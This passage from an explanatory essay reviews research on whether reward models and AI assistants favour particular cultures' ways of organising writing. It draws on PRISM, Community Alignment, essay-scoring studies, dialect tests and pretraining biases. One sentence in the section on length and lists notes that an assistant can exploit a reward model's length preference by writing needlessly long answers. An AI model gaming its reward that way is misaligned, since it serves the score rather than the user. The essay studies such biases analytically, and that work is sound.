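The result most relevant to contrastive rhetoric is that the country where participants lived had no significant effect on any of the five ratings, once the analysis accounted for gender, age, politics and ethnicity. The closest to an exception was helpfulness, which the survey defined partly as clarity. Participants in Germany rated it slightly lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.073). Clyne's evidence that German academics organise their writing differently from English-speaking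 ones might have suggested a larger gap.

However, this analysis compared average ratings rather than which responses people preferred, and equal averages can hide opposite preferences, as they can with essay marks. Ali and colleagues also did not train separate German and American models or measure where a response put its main point. Their experiment is good evidence that raters' values can affect a model, but it provides very little evidence about whether they affect how the model organises its responses.

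In a smaller experiment, Stanford researchers did separate raters by country, and they looked at style. They tested whether a model trained on people's choices in neutral conversations would pick up other traits of their country. They used PRISM, the dataset that records its raters' backgrounds, and took only conversations in which raters had not been asked to discuss values or controversial topics. They selected about 600 pairs of responses from each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico). Each pair consisted of a rater's highest- and lowest-scored responses. The researchers trained four copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on these pairs, using DPO with β at 0.1.

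They then compared 150 texts from the American-trained model with 140 from the British-trained one on 22 stylistic features. Only three differed reliably. The American-trained model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British-trained model used more question marks. All three differences were small, at most 0.27 standard deviations. With 22 comparisons, about one should pass the usual significance test by chance.

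A classifier using all 22 features correctly identified which model had written a text 52.7% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 46% to 61% across different parts of the data, so it was not reliably better than guessing. Two models trained on different samples of American choices might differ as much as these did.

The researchers also used questions from international surveys to test whether the models had absorbed their countries' opinions. The American and British models matched their own countries slightly better than the other three, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched their own slightly worse. None of these differences was statistically reliable. All four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests a shared cause, such as the original model's training text.

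These null results count against a strong version of the suspicion, that a few hundred ordinary choices can give an assistant a recognisable national style. They are weaker evidence about commercial training, which uses far more labels and much larger models. Colons and question marks are also poor measures of the order of ideas, since a writer can use either and put the conclusion anywhere. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) fine-tuned reward models on PRISM choices from seven countries, but it tested how well they predicted each country's choices, which does not show whether the order of ideas influenced those choices.

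## Do people in different countries prefer different assistant responses?

A reward model trained on American choices would serve people in Brazil or India badly only if their preferences differed from Americans'. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of judgements of AI responses from people in dozens of countries, and these people disagree a great deal. But the largest studies were designed to measure differences in values, so they provide little evidence about how people want answers organised.

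### What would a fair comparison look like?

To find out whether Brazilians and Americans differ over the two lease answers, a researcher should show both groups the same facts and recommendation, in both orders and in their own language. The researcher should also vary which answer appears first on the screen and ask about many subjects besides leases, in case the preference is specific to one subject.

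*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) describes an experiment with about half of this design. Japanese native speakers read five emails, including a request, a refusal and an apology. A language model had translated each email from English three times, once with no advice about Japanese readers, once with a little, and once with detailed advice on Japanese manners. Every participant judged all three versions, so no version could score lower just because it had harsher readers. But the experiment had no readers from other countries, so it can't show whether Japanese readers are unusual.

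The analysis matters as much as the design. In a choice between two responses, the rater's nationality is the same whichever response they pick. Nationality can affect the choice only by changing how much weight the rater gives to some feature of the responses. A simple model of this is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(a·d + b·g·d)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The value of d is 1 if y₁ puts the conclusion first and y₂ puts it last, −1 if they are the other way round, and 0 if both use the same order. The value of g is 0 for an American and 1 for a Brazilian. So a is the weight Americans give to order, and b is the difference between their weight and the Brazilians'. If 60% of Americans and 70% of Brazilians choose the conclusion-first answer, a is 0.41 and b is 0.44. If 70% of both groups choose it, b is zero. Brazilians then have a clear preference, but not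 a Brazilian one.

A real analysis would add terms for length, accuracy and tone.

Many studies ask for ratings instead of choices, which raises the problem of measurement invariance. A rating scale is invariant if two people with the same opinion of a response give it the same score, whichever group they belong to. If Brazilians give an assistant an average of 80 out of 100 and Japanese people give it 60, the Japanese participants may be sparing with high marks, or the assistant may serve them worse. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that their data can't separate the two explanations. Adjusting everyone's scores to the same average would correct for harsh marking, but it would also erase any evidence that some people got worse answers.

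Paired choices avoid the problem because a strict rater and a generous one can still prefer the same response, just as strict and generous markers can prefer the same essay. But a choice doesn't show whether either rater was satisfied with the response.

### How many raters would it take?

A standard formula gives the number of independent judgements, n, that a researcher needs from each group to tell two percentages apart:

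n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that choose the conclusion-first answer. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference to 5% when the groups are the same, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If the shares are 60% and 70%, each group needs 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 judgements. If they are 60% and 65%, each group needs nearly 1,470.

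Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because someone who likes early conclusions will tend to choose them repeatedly. Researchers allow for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements each rater makes and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same rater. If ρ is 0.1 and each rater makes 20 judgements, the multiplier is 2.9. The researcher then needs about 1,024 judgements from each group, which takes 52 raters per group.

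| Judgements per rater | Raters needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 353 |
| 5 | 99 |
| 20 | 52 |
| 100 | 39 |

Collecting more ratings from each person soon stops helping. Even with unlimited ratings from each person, 35 raters per group would be slightly too few, because researchers would know those raters' tastes perfectly but not their country's.

These figures are modest by the standards of AI companies, but they assume that the two responses in every pair differ in order. If only one pair in ten differs this way, the researcher needs ten times as many judgements.

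A large number of votes also can't make up for a missing comparison group. The French government runs a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. *compar:IA* (2026) reports more than 250,000 votes there by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses 137,293 of the site's decisive French votes to study whether formatting, length and varied vocabulary help a response win. Those votes are enough to measure a preference among the site's French-speaking visitors, but showing that the preference is distinctively French would require repeating the analysis with voters elsewhere who had asked similar questions.

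### Seventy-five countries, fifty words

PRISM has the widest geographical range of the main datasets. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics they chose. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

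To compare regions, Kirk and colleagues turned the scores into wins and losses between models, counting scores within 5 points of each other as a tie. They then imagined a community that starts with one model and repeatedly considers a randomly chosen challenger, switching to it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins. The model the community spends the most time with ranks first.

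The models' rankings varied by region. Compared with its overall rank, Llama-7b placed seven places lower among participants in Asia, Mistral-7b seven places higher in Africa, and PaLM 2 four places lower in the United States. Models with almost equal scores can swap several places because of a few votes, so even a seven-place shift in a list of 21 models may not reflect a large difference in preference.

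The regional samples are also small for this purpose. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants, the groups' favourites were spread almost evenly among the top ten models. A group of that size supplied only about 14 contests for each pair of models, and even the 1,246 people in the main analysis supplied only 168. The ranking method combines evidence from many pairs, so it doesn't need 353 contests for each pair, but some of the regional shifts could easily be due to chance.

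Others could reflect what people talked about. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region, and some models handled controversy better than ordinary requests. A model could therefore rank lower in a region because people there asked different questions, even if they would have judged the same answers in the same way. The regions are also unevenly covered. *PRISM-X* (2026), which brought back 530 of the participants to test personalised training, lists South Africa among a handful of countries that supplied especially many people, so "Africa" in these rankings may largely mean South Africa.

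The bigger problem for studying organisation is that participants all spoke English and Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the scores. Both lease answers would fit within that limit, so some responses may have differed in order. But a reader would reach a late recommendation in a few seconds, and the digressions and slow developments that contrastive rhetoric describes need more room.

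Kirk and colleagues examined a few features of form in 30,049 responses. Scores rose by 2.7 points for every 100 extra characters and by 7.2 for a list, and fell by 10.8 for line breaks and 9.0 for a refusal to answer. A list usually contains line breaks, so those two effects partly cancel. Together with three other features, these explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. The researchers did not measure where the main point came in a response or test whether any feature mattered more in one region than in another.

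### Five countries and four kinds of answer

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to a fair comparison. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as how to overcome stage fright or what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece, and chose one of four short answers to each, which gave about 60,000 choices per country.

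Meta's Llama 3.3 model wrote all four answers, one by default and the other three to express different values. Most of these sets used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from international surveys. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression.

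People within each country disagreed widely, but the distribution of preferences was similar across the five countries. These scales separate countries well in surveys about God, abortion or national pride, but they did not do so for everyday requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the requests weren't political. Someone's views on religion may have little to do with the advice they want about stage fright.

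The best-known result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. The researchers got this figure by taking the lowest score that any model had on each scale and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore measures overlap in values and doesn't mean that people disliked 59% of the answers.

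The calculation left out every case in which people chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude these cases. The default usually expressed secular or self-expression values, so people had two answers of that kind to choose from and only one of the opposite kind. But how often people chose the default is probably better evidence than the 41% of whether they are satisfied with ordinary AI answers.

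The 26-point gap between the United States and India is far too large to be chance, and its cause is unclear. Careless participants are unlikely to account for all of it. People clicking at random would pick the default 25% of the time, so if attentive Indians had chosen exactly as Americans did, about 72% of the Indian choices would have to be random to produce the gap. Indian participants may have preferred the values in the other answers, and may also have found the default less natural after translation.

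Professional translators had translated the English requests and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and the Indian participants could choose Hindi or English. Translation kept the content the same, as a fair comparison requires, but it also kept the English organisation in every language. If Hindi readers would have preferred the advice in a different order, they could not find it in any of the four answers.

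Having a model write separately in each language would create a different problem. When Zhang and colleagues asked a smaller Llama model for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, it wrote one long paragraph in English and a numbered list of five reasons between short passages of prose in Hindi. They present this as an example of different values, but the organisation also differs, so a reader's choice between the two would be hard to interpret.

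### Preferences that nobody can express

The survey also shows why ordinary preference labels may miss disagreements. Suppose someone tells an assistant they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, the two groups' labels may look identical.

Developers usually generate candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that this produced little variety in values. On average, only 15% of four-candidate sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that emphasised survival values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably increase this variety.

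To fix this, they asked the model for all four answers at once and told it that the answers should represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The shares rose to 60% and 53%.

To test whether this affects what a model can learn, they took prompts from PRISM, used GPT-4o to label the candidate response that best expressed a chosen value, such as tradition, and trained Llama models on the labels. With ordinary candidates, even ones from 21 different models, training barely moved the models towards the chosen value. When the candidates were deliberately different, the fine-tuned models expressed the value more strongly than the original model in about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the percentages may partly reflect what GPT-4o counts as tradition.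 But the same judge was used for every kind of candidate, which makes the contrast between them convincing.

Asking a model for diverse values wouldn't necessarily vary how its answers are organised, since it can express four sets of values in four answers that all begin with the conclusion. The model would need an instruction to give the same advice in different orders.

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Its 3,603 raters came from the same five countries as the 15,000 people in the survey but were a separate group. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 shared prompts. For 44% of the comparisons, the raters also explained their choice. Those explanations might be the best existing place to look for national differences in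 how people want responses organised, because a rater who disliked a response for putting its answer late could say so.

### Experiments that changed the manner

Some experiments deliberately varied a robot's or chatbot's manner. The clearest example is *When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010), in which Chinese and American participants made decisions with a robot that gave its advice either implicitly or explicitly. The Chinese participants changed their decisions more when the advice was implicit, and the Americans when it was explicit.

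The effect of directness depended on the participants' background, which is the kind of result that b in the choice formula would capture. The Chinese participants also had a more negative attitude to robots and relied less on their advice in general, but that alone would have lowered their response to both styles. The experiment is better evidence for a cultural difference in responses to directness than anything in PRISM or Community Alignment. However, people can change a decision without liking the advice, and they may respond differently to implicit advice from a robot than to implicit advice in text.

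Related studies are less consistent. According to *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024), Rau, Li and colleagues found that Germans preferred a robot to disagree explicitly, while Chinese participants preferred it to do so implicitly. Disagreement is delicate in any conversation, so the preference may not extend to ordinary advice. In *Explicit, Neutral, or Implicit*, Sanoubari and Young showed Indian and American participants a video of three robots and asked how suitable each was for a range of tasks. They report an association between culture and preferred style for one task, caring for older adults.

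In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat by text with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food. They randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. One had a human name, an informal tone, emojis and uneven response times. Another was warmer and asked friendly follow-up questions. The third had both sets of features, and the fourth had neither.

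In Brazil, humanlike versions made people more inclined to use the chatbot again and to say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but no added warmth had the opposite effect. Measurement invariance is less of a concern here than in a comparison of national averages, because each country had its own group using the plain version. If Japanese participants gave lower scores to everything, the difference between versions would stay the same.

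But each version had only about 100 users per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe the national results as exploratory. They compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, producing 108 estimates. About five would look significant by chance even if the chatbot's manner made no difference in any country. All the versions could also organise their answers in the same way, so the experiment tests friendliness and informality more than rhetoric.

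### One's own culture, or the machine's answer?

People can prefer their own culture and still be influenced more by something else. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) studied how people in 14 countries, each with a different language, interpret stories. They machine-translated a summary of one novel from each country into all 14 languages and asked three people per language to write the moral of each story. For example, one reader of an Egyptian story concluded that the meaning of life comes from one's passions.

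In a second survey, people from the same backgrounds read five of the stories and chose between pairs of morals, making more than 2,100 choices in all. The morals varied in whether they came from the reader's own language and country and whether they had been written for that story. Readers strongly preferred morals written for the story and slightly preferred morals by people from their own culture.

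But they preferred GPT-4o's morals to both in every comparison, even when people from their own culture had written the human moral for the same story. GPT-4o was instructed to answer as a native speaker from the country in question, but its morals still varied less between languages than the human ones did.

This complicates the idea that an assistant serves people worse when it ignores their culture. Readers may have cared more about polish, or about a lesson that nearly everyone accepts, than about cultural fit. Wu and Piper found that the morals the AI wrote were more often based on widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and less often on contested ones such as power. Readers in 14 countries can therefore prefer the same answer because it is acceptable in all of them.

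The human morals may have been at a disadvantage, though. Before the survey, Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of them because they looked suspiciously like AI text. If people had written some of those, the researchers removed the human answers most similar to the AI morals that readers went on to prefer. Readers also made an average of about 150 choices per language, spread over several kinds of comparison, which is too few to say much about any one country. And each moral was a single sentence, so readers could compare ideas and wording but not the order of an argument.

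### How much does country explain?

People score even trivial responses very differently. In PRISM, eight people who typed "hello" received the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and scored it anywhere from 21 to 100. Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which different people scored identical replies to identical prompts. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35.4 points. When the same person scored an identical reply more than once, the gap averaged 5.8 points.

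So most of the disagreement isn't just people placing the slider imprecisely. It could still come from people using the scale differently, and the PRISM data can't show how much of it does. There are also few cases, and many are greetings.

The Community Alignment survey reports how often people in each of five countries chose Llama's default answer. By a rough estimate from these figures, differences between the national averages account for about 3% of the total variation in whether people chose it. The other 97% lies within countries. It includes people's lasting tastes, but also their passing whims and differences between requests, so not all of it can be attributed to individuals.

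The 3% of variation explained by country includes the gap between 61% in the United States and 35% in India. The share is small because yes-or-no choices vary a lot within any group that isn't nearly unanimous. If 70% of one country and 40% of another chose the conclusion-first lease answer, country would explain only 9% of the variation, even though the majorities would prefer opposite answers. With 70% and 60%, it would explain about 1%. A developer choosing a default order for each country should therefore look at the percentages themselves, because an important difference between countries may explain only a small share of the variation.

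Country seems to matter more for some questions than for others. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on answers to an international survey of values by 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It identified a person's country 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is compatible with the similar distributions in Community Alignment, because the countries were different and a classifier can combine small differences across dozens of answers to identify a country, even if the countries overlap heavily on each answer.

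*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) measured how closely Europeans' survey answers matched those of various AI models, and compared how well country and a set of 15 social and demographic factors predicted the match. The results depended on the questions. With one set, country alone predicted the match at least as well as all 15 factors together, for every model. With another, country explained much less for several of the models, including those from the GPT and DeepSeek families. The paper suggests that questions about broad, value-laden topics may mainly pick up a country's political climate and media. A large national difference in survey answers is therefore a poor guide to how much countries differ on less political matters, such as where to put the recommendation in an answer about a lease.

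## Do existing reward models favour one culture's way of writing?

Testing companies were training automated essay scorers long before AI companies trained reward models. An essay scorer learns from essays people have marked and predicts the mark they would give a new one, much as a reward model predicts which response a rater would choose. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, warned that essay scorers could inherit the biases of the people who supplied the marks. Researchers have found that some scorers treat writers from certain countries differently, but the raters' conventions don't seem to be the main reason.

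### When the machine and the markers disagree

The best-documented scorer is e-rater, owned by the American testing organisation ETS. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) compared e-rater with human raters on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. It found that their average scores were almost identical for most groups, but that e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than people did. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) puts that gap at more than half a point on the six-point scale for one of the exam's two essays.

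Essays from Taiwan did not show this gap, though they should have if a Chinese way of organising essays had caused it. In an earlier report that Perelman quotes, Bridgeman and colleagues suggested that coaching schools on the mainland might be responsible. Students there may have memorised long passages, which e-rater scored highly for grammar and structure but human raters marked down as slightly off topic. Perelman, a critic of machine scoring, suspects that native speakers of Mandarin also benefited because e-rater missed many errors with "a" and "the".

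The pattern differed on TOEFL, the English exam for foreign students. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, describes a 2012 study in which e-rater inflated scores for students from Taiwan as well as Korea, China and Hong Kong. The gap for mainland China was 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 on the GRE, according to TOEFL Resources' *A few more e-rater notes*, a post on a test-preparation blog.

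A scorer can produce gaps like these even if its human raters were fair. E-rater measures features such as grammar, vocabulary and length, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, concluded that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules instead. For example, a rater might never give more than 3 to an essay that doesn't answer the question, even if its grammar is good. In a weighted sum, good grammar can make up for the missing answer. E-rater's scores could therefore be close to human scores on average but too high for a group whose essays combine good grammar with weak content. A reward model could make the same kind of error even if no rater had a cultural preference.

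Older scorers also measured organisation crudely. Perelman explains that e-rater estimated it from the number of parts in an essay and their average length. *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores* (Barkaoui and Woodworth, 2023) describes a 2006 experiment in which McGee reordered the sentences in a set of essays and the automated scores stayed the same. A scorer that ignores sentence order can't reward early conclusions, so the gaps it produces between countries are weak evidence for or against Kaplan's claim.

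### A newer scorer with the opposite tendency

Scorers built on language models can respond to much more of a text. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 marked essays. The model scored 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages, and Gayed compared its scores with human ratings, which were available only as low, medium and high bands.

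Among essays that human raters had placed in the same band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On its scale from 0 to 5, the gap was 0.33 points for medium essays, 0.30 for high ones and 0.21 for low ones. The model moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays to a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's. The mix of languages in the 480 training essays didn't explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of them, yet the model scored Korean speakers' essays lower than average for their band and Spanish speakers' essays higher.

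Gayed offers two explanations. The model's scores may depend on features linked to a first language, such as rhetorical organisation, sentence structure or typical errors. Or the European essays may have been better than the East Asian ones in the same band. Human raters put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers', so the German essays in the medium band were probably closer to the top of that band than the Japanese ones.

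The share of essays in each band gives a rough estimate of this second effect. If each language group's scores follow a bell curve, the European essays in the medium band would be about 0.1 points better on average, roughly a third of the gap Gayed found. Errors by the human raters could explain some of the rest, because a medium mark is more likely to be too low when the essay comes from a group that usually does well. The remainder could come from organisation, but it could equally come from grammar or vocabulary.

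According to The Hechinger Report, another recent AI grader also reversed e-rater's pattern, giving Asian American students lower marks than human raters did. Many of these students will have learned to write in American schools, so a foreign convention is an unlikely explanation. Some automated scorers have favoured Asian writers and others have penalised them on similar tasks, so the design of the scorer clearly matters as well as the people who marked the training essays.

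### The same answer in another dialect

Researchers can test whether a reward model favours one way of writing by giving it two versions of the same answer and comparing the scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) did this for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used a set of rules to convert the conversations in RewardBench, a public test of reward models, from mainstream American English into African American Language, then tested 17 reward models on both versions.

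After Mire and colleagues converted the text to African American Language, the 17 models' accuracy at picking the better response fell by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In direct comparisons of the two versions of each response, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They favoured mainstream answers even when the user's question was in African American Language.

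But the results were mixed when Mire and colleagues used pairs written by people. Each pair matched a social media post or transcribed speech in African American Language with a mainstream version of the same text. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the African American Language versions higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts were unlike an assistant's answers and came without a question, so the reward models may have scored them unpredictably. The converted texts had a different problem, because some of the conversion rules changed spelling to imitate pronunciation. One converted answer asked the user to "uploat" some blood test results, which a reward model could score lower because it looks like a typing error.

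It is also unclear which dialect an assistant should use. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot less desirable and less trustworthy when it used that dialect than when it used standard English. Some users may therefore prefer the mainstream answers that a reward model scores higher, but a model that is worse at recognising helpful answers to questions in their dialect would still serve them badly.

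This experiment is about dialect, and its conversion rules did not change the order of ideas. But its method would suit the lease answers well, because it compares two versions of a text that are meant to have the same content.

### Can reward models recognise good writing in English and Chinese?

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing taste in writing. Its dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres ranging from product manuals to poetry. Language models wrote the texts, and the researchers removed those with serious grammatical or factual errors. Trained raters then scored each text from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity, style and emotional effect. A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three raters agreed on which text was better.

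The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the text that people preferred. The first four are standard reward models, which output only a score. The last three generate written reasoning before giving a judgment.

| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 46.8% | 51.2% |
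| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The standard models averaged 52.7%, which Ying and colleagues describe as no better than chance. But RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6%, clearly better than chance, since random guessing on 1,200 pairs would nearly always score between 47% and 53%. AceMath-7B comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so there was little reason to expect it to judge poetry well.

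Two of the English results also look suspicious. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same accuracy in seven of the eight genres and the same average, although they are very different in size. At least one set of figures is probably a copying error. Excluding both models' English results raises the average for standard models to 54.7%, so this makes little difference to the overall conclusion.

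Ying and colleagues' comparison between types of model is less secure. They contrast the standard models' 52.7% with 81.8% for models that reason first, but 81.8% is one model's score in English. The three reasoning models average about 65% across both languages, which is about 12 percentage points above the standard models instead of 29.

The results don't show that reward models favour an English way of writing. Four English speakers with native or near-native fluency judged the English texts, and seven native Mandarin speakers judged the Chinese ones. The two groups didn't judge the same texts, so the dataset can't show whether their tastes differ. Bilingual experts also checked a sample to make sure that both groups applied equivalent standards, which may have removed some of the differences studied in contrastive rhetoric.

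Most of the standard reward models could barely predict English-speaking raters' taste, and two of them did better in Chinese, which suggests that the models had not mainly learned that taste. They had more likely learned to recognise mistakes and unhelpful answers, and struggled when both texts were competent.

### Whose choices do reward models predict best?

Researchers can use PRISM, the dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with AI models, to check reward models against users from different places. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, calculated how often nine reward models ranked two responses in the same order as the person who scored them. They compared this agreement rate between groups.

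The gap between the locations with the highest and lowest agreement ranged from 2.7 percentage points for one model to 8.1 for another. Differences by religion were often larger, reaching 16.1 points. Gender made less difference for most models.

Comparing the highest and lowest groups exaggerates the differences, because measured rates vary by chance even when the groups don't differ. Suppose ten groups each supply 500 comparisons, and a reward model's true agreement rate with every group is 60%. The highest and lowest measured rates would still typically be almost 7 percentage points apart. Li and colleagues used a statistical test that allows for this, and found significant differences by location for eight of the nine models. But the test assumes that all the comparisons are independent, while each PRISM participant supplied many of them, so it overstates the strength of the evidence.

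The cause of the gaps is also uncertain. PRISM participants in different regions chose different topics, and a reward model may predict preferences less accurately on some topics than on others. Agreement would be lower in a region where people scored responses less consistently, even if their average taste was the same. Because PRISM limited responses to 50 words, the way they were organised probably explains little of the gaps.

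Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and similar models to answer controversial questions as if they belonged to particular groups, then had a reward model score the answers. Answers written as someone from the United States averaged −5.30, and those written as someone from Latin America and the Caribbean averaged −6.10. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference of 0.8 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 69% that a rater would choose the American answer.

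This isn't a general preference for Western answers, because the Asian persona averaged −5.44, higher than the British persona (−5.70) and the Australian and New Zealand persona (−5.88). More importantly, a language model wrote all these answers, so they show how that model imitates an Asian or British person. The answers also expressed opinions on controversial subjects, and the reward model's scores may reflect those opinions.

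To narrow the gaps, Li and colleagues trained reward models to give the different groups' answers more similar scores. For a model based on Llama 3.2, this reduced the average gap in agreement from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points, but it also lowered the model's score for recognising good chat responses from 91.6 to 81.8. A smaller gap doesn't by itself make a reward model better, since one that gave every answer the same score would have no cultural preference but would be useless for training.

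### Are length, lists and confidence cultural?

Reward models have several known preferences about presentation. Li and colleagues call the preference for length the most extensively studied, and an assistant can exploit it by writing longer answers than people need. Other research has found a preference for lists, and even for bold text in a reward model whose training labels included no examples of it. Zhou and colleagues (2024), cited by Mire and colleagues, found a bias against expressions of uncertainty.

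The preference for length probably isn't specific to one culture. Longer answers often contain more information, so raters almost anywhere could choose them, and a reward model could then learn to reward length itself. This happens easily in essay marking. Barkaoui and Woodworth report that length is one of the strongest predictors of human marks and accounted for about 60% of the variation in e-rater's scores. To test how far such shortcuts could go, Perelman and three students wrote a program that generated long, meaningless essays. E-rater gave 16 of 38 the top score, and 14 of those had between 950 and 999 words.

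Ying and colleagues describe the pairs in WritingPreferenceBench as matched for length, but the preferred texts were longer on average in both English (1,450 words compared with 840) and Chinese (1,874 compared with 1,458). A few very long texts account for much of this gap, and the medians are closer together, but it goes in the same direction for both groups of raters. The better stories may simply have been longer.

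It is harder to tell whether a preference for lists is cultural. PRISM participants gave higher scores to responses with lists, but nobody has shown that this held in every region. Lists make an answer easier to skim, which would appeal to a busy rater from any country. But under the WritingPreferenceBench guidelines, both English and Chinese raters had to mark down rigid templates, such as starting every paragraph with a subheading. People who like structure in instructions may dislike it in a story, so genre could matter more than culture here too.

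Of these preferences, the one for confidence is the most likely to reflect a cultural convention. Comparisons of academic articles have found English ones more assertive than Polish ones. An answer that begins "The one-year lease is the better choice" sounds more confident than one that first sets out reasons to hesitate. But an uncertain answer may also be less useful, or a sign that the model doesn't know, and raters who reject it for that reason would train a reward model to score hedged answers lower in general. Deciding between these explanations would require training reward models on labels from different countries, then comparing how they score equally accurate answers that differ in how confident they sound.

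### Preferences that come from the base model

A reward model can also have preferences that its raters never expressed, because it keeps some tendencies of the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied this by having each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

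One study compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The Llama group ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively high, while the Gemma group favoured words about love and relationships. In an earlier study, Christian and colleagues found the same contrast between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The top-ranked words were forms of "Freedom" in the Llama version and forms of "Love" in the Gemma version.

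To test the cause, they trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings and labels. The difference between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start and narrowed during training. It never disappeared with small datasets, and removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. HelpSteer3 has about 40,000 samples. A reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both the others after 100,000 comparisons.

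Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original base models gave to the words, before any preference training. At least part of the bias therefore came from the base models' training text, or from how their developers trained them on it. Meta's and Google's own raters might also have contributed, because the starting models had already learned to act as assistants.

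A preference for early conclusions could survive in the same way. If a base model had been trained mostly on articles and web pages that put the main point first, a reward model built on it might start with a preference for that order. Labels from raters with no such preference would do little to change that. Inherited tendencies could also explain some of Gayed's results, since Gemma had already been trained on far more text than the 480 essays.

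This remains an extrapolation from single words, which can't show how ideas are ordered. Christian and colleagues suggest that preference training handles style and tone well, but that values are harder to change. They didn't test that contrast, but if they are right, a habit of organising text in a certain way might fade sooner than a preference for "Freedom" over "Love".

### Testing order alone

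None of these reward model studies changed only the order of ideas or only how directly an answer makes its point. McGee's sentence-order experiment came closest, but it used an essay scorer from a much earlier generation.

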